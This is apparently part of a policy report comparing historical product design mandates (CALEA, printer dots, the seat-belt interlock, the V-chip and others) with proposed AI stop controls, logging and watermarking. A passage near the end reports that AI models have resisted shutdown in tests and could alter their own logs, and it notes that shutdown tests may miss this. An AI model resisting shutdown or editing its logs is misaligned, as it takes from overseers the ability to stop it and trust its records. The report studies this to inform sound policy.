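| Case | Few firms? | Users accept it? | Substitutes scarce? | Clear authority? | Security upkeep? | What happened |
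|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALEA | No | Yes | Only at first | Yes for telephones | Weak | Worked on newer switches after long delays |
| Printer dots | Yes | Yes, while secret | No | No known law | None known | Lasted for decades, with a small effect on counterfeiting |
| Broadcast flag | No | No | No | No | Never operated | A court struck it down before it took effect |
| UHF tuners | Fairly few | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Reached over half of homes by 1969, with unclear benefits |
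| Seat-belt interlock | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, until 1974 | Not needed | Doubled belt use, then Congress ended the requirement |
| Audio copy limits | Fairly few | Doubtful | No | Yes | Unknown | Computers made them irrelevant |
| V-chip | Fairly few | Yes, but most ignored it | Yes | Yes | Not needed | In nearly every new set, but little used |
| Emergency call location | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Regular testing | Large improvement, but floor level still weak |
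| Banknote detection | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Voluntary | Yes | Still running, and deters mainly casual counterfeiters |

These entries are judgements made with knowledge of how each case ended. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so nine cases are too few to establish how much each condition matters, though they can show where one clearly wasn't enough or wasn't necessary.

The condition about substitutes has the best support. Inkjets made the dots less effective, computers bypassed the audio limits, and conversations moved to messaging apps that CALEA didn't cover. In each case the mandated feature could keep working as intended while the activity it was meant to control moved elsewhere. People can also disable the feature itself. Drivers couldn't easily buy a new car without the interlock, so they disconnected it.

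The number of firms to regulate affects how quickly a feature gets built, but has much less effect on what users do afterwards. Having few firms helped the manufacturers agree on the dots and the FCC negotiate with the national carriers. The carmakers were also few, and they installed the interlock on time, but their customers still defeated it. CALEA covered more than 1,000 carriers, yet the large ones that auditors interviewed reported full compliance on their newer switches.

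Clear statutory authority protects a mandate in court, but legislators can still revoke that authority if voters object. NHTSA had clear enough authority to require the interlock until Congress took it away. Authority that lasts can support later requirements. The FCC relied on the 1962 UHF law four decades later to require digital tuners, which it phased in to limit the cost. Voluntary arrangements can work without a statute as long as no manufacturer wants to leave.

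There is little evidence on security upkeep, because several of these features gave attackers nothing to exploit. The clearest evidence comes from CALEA, whose security was neglected, and from banknote detection, which its sponsors have maintained for more than 20 years.

The V-chip is an exception to the pattern because it met every condition that applied to it, but most parents never used it. The five conditions don't cover whether anyone is ready to use the feature once it exists. Emergency centres likewise weren't ready to use height measurements, because they couldn't convert them. This suggests that every large AI provider could watermark its pictures and offer a free detector, and hardly anyone would check a picture. A survey of detector use a year or two after the European and Californian rules took effect would test that prediction.

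### What is different about AI

Very few companies develop the most capable models, so regulators can negotiate with all of them, much as the FCC did with the four national carriers. This makes developers more likely to build stop controls and logs on time. It helps less with marking, because many more companies and individuals can offer an image generator.

Providers of hosted models can also update them centrally. In 1969, five years after the UHF deadline, almost half of television homes still had no set that could receive UHF, because people hadn't yet replaced their old ones. Central updates avoid that wait, which improves the outlook for all three capabilities. But they also make compliance harder to verify. An inspector who finds a V-chip in a television can assume it will still be there next year, whereas a provider can weaken a model's control the day after an inspection.

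Rapid change makes detailed rules become obsolete sooner, but it also makes exemptions for older products less of a problem. The Audio Home Recording Act's definitions were out of date within seven years, and AI is changing faster than home recording did. By the time a regulator finishes writing a rule that names a particular technique or type of system, the main risk could come from something else. But AI companies replace their leading models within months, so most users of hosted services may soon move on from any older models that a law exempts.

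The outlook for mandates is worse for AI than in any of the nine cases because model weights can be copied. A counterfeiter who wanted to avoid the dots had to buy a different machine, and customs officers could at least try to stop imports of a banned product. A copy of an open-weight model costs almost nothing to make and works as well as the original. The closest parallels are free radio software and music files, and device mandates never controlled the copies of either. The problem is worst for marking, since many image generators run on a home computer.

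The last difference is that an AI model might itself interfere with a required safety feature, which has no real precedent in the older cases. AI models have sometimes resisted shutdown in tests, whereas a telephone switch doesn't try to keep running when its owner turns it off. A model with enough access might also alter its own logs. This lowers confidence in stop controls and logging in particular, though we can't tell from the older cases by how much.

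The interlock is a partial parallel because it too faced opponents who adapted. Its designers blocked the two most common ways of silencing the earlier buzzer, leaving the belt permanently fastened and tying a knot in it, so drivers disconnected the interlock instead. NHTSA had tested it beforehand in rental cars, where belt use was 56 percent, compared with 23 percent in cars with no device. But people are less likely to tamper with a rented car than with their own, and about a third of the drivers in the trial said they would disconnect the system if the car were theirs. A shutdown test has the same weakness if the model can't interfere with the control during the test, because the result is then weak evidence of how the model would behave if it later had access to the surrounding software.

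### Are mandated features a recurring mistake?

Legal scholars have argued about regulation through design since the 1990s. Cohen (2023) traces the field to Joel Reidenberg's article "Lex Informatica" and Lawrence Lessig's book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*. Lessig's central idea was that software can control behaviour much as law does. A car that can't exceed the speed limit removes the driver's choice to break it and risk a fine.

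Lessig worried that people might not realise a restriction built into a product came from the government. Tien, writing in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, replied that much ordinary law, including farm subsidies and tax breaks, is just as obscure, but thought that regulation through design had further transparency problems that Lessig had missed. The printer dots are a good example of Lessig's concern, since owners couldn't object to a feature they had never heard of.

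The strongest case that mandated features are a recurring mistake rests on a general pattern rather than any single failure. A law fixes a capability at one moment, but the technology and the attackers move on. The people the feature was meant to catch disable it or switch to something else, while ordinary users are left with the cost and the security risk. Foley (2019), in *Regulating Contested Reality*, a history of encryption policy, cites two well-known statements of this view from 2015. "Keys Under Doormats", by Harold Abelson, Matt Blaze and other security experts, warned against requiring access to encrypted data. "Doomed to Repeat History?", by Andi Wilson Thompson, Danielle Kehl and Kevin Bankston, drew similar lessons from the 1990s.

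The Daily Economy's *SaltTyphoon Hackers Exploit ‘Backdoor’ Installed by Congress* extends the argument to AI, warning that laws requiring companies to disclose how their models work could help attackers find weaknesses. It favors leaving the balance between privacy and security to the market. The comparison with CALEA is loose, because publishing a document doesn't give anyone a way into a system. Relying on the market is also a poor answer when the harm falls on people who aren't the company's customers, as it did when an AI agent attacked Hugging Face. The security argument is much stronger against a requirement to store every user's conversations or to give an outside authority direct control of a model.

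The opposing view is that a mandate on a few large firms can work because it doesn't try to cover everyone. Hurwitz (2017), in *EncryptionCongress mod (Apple + CALEA)*, defended a version of this for encryption, and considered requiring mass-market platforms above a certain size either to avoid strong end-to-end encryption or to keep the ability to disclose unencrypted content. Experts and careful criminals could still have used strong encryption on smaller services, but the police would have regained access to most people's messages. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act apply similar reasoning when they limit their bill to developers with very large revenues.

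For encryption, that proposal would have covered few firms but weakened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people to reach a much smaller number of suspects, some of whom would have moved to an exempt service. A stop control on a hosted model doesn't take comparable protection away from users, because the provider can already turn the service off. It also targets harm that comes from the provider's own system, so it can still help if some customers leave. The narrow proposal is therefore more convincing for shutdown than for encryption, where Hurwitz defended it.

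Georgetown Law (2025) argues more broadly for building oversight into technology. It recommends more experimental rules and "governance seams", places in a digital system where regulators can see what is happening. This approach would suit a fast-changing technology better than a fixed list of features. But the seams could become targets for attackers, so they would need the security upkeep that CALEA lacked.

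Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger take a position between the two. In *Saving Governance-By-Design* (2018), they identify four recurring faults. Lawmakers choose technical fixes that are too broad and inflexible, and they promote one value while neglecting others. Regulators lack expertise and suitable powers, and important decisions are made in private or look purely technical. Several of the nine cases show these faults. NHTSA imposed the interlock without adequate trials, the flag put copyright ahead of people's freedom to modify their own equipment, and central banks and manufacturers agreed on the dots in private.

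Mulligan and Bamberger want restraint in design so that rules can adapt, priority for human and public rights, regulators with broad authority and technical skill, and decisions made in public. They don't conclude that governments should give up on such mandates. But their four case studies are all of political battles, so their evidence is biased towards troubled mandates, as are the three precedents here. *Public Law Norms for "Governance-by-Design"* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2018) dates Congress's first experiment with "surveillance by design" to the mid-1990s, but design mandates in general are older, and one of them, the UHF tuner requirement, caused much less conflict.

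The most useful disagreement between the two camps is about who has to cooperate for a feature to work. The record favours the sceptics when a feature depends on users who would rather not have it, as the interlock and the flag did. A narrow mandate has a reasonable chance when a few companies can operate the feature themselves and its purpose doesn't depend on keeping unwilling users, as with emergency call location. Marks meant to catch deliberate fakes belong in the first group, while a stop control on a hosted model mostly belongs in the second. The main doubt about the stop control is whether the model itself will cooperate, an issue that didn't arise with any earlier mandate.
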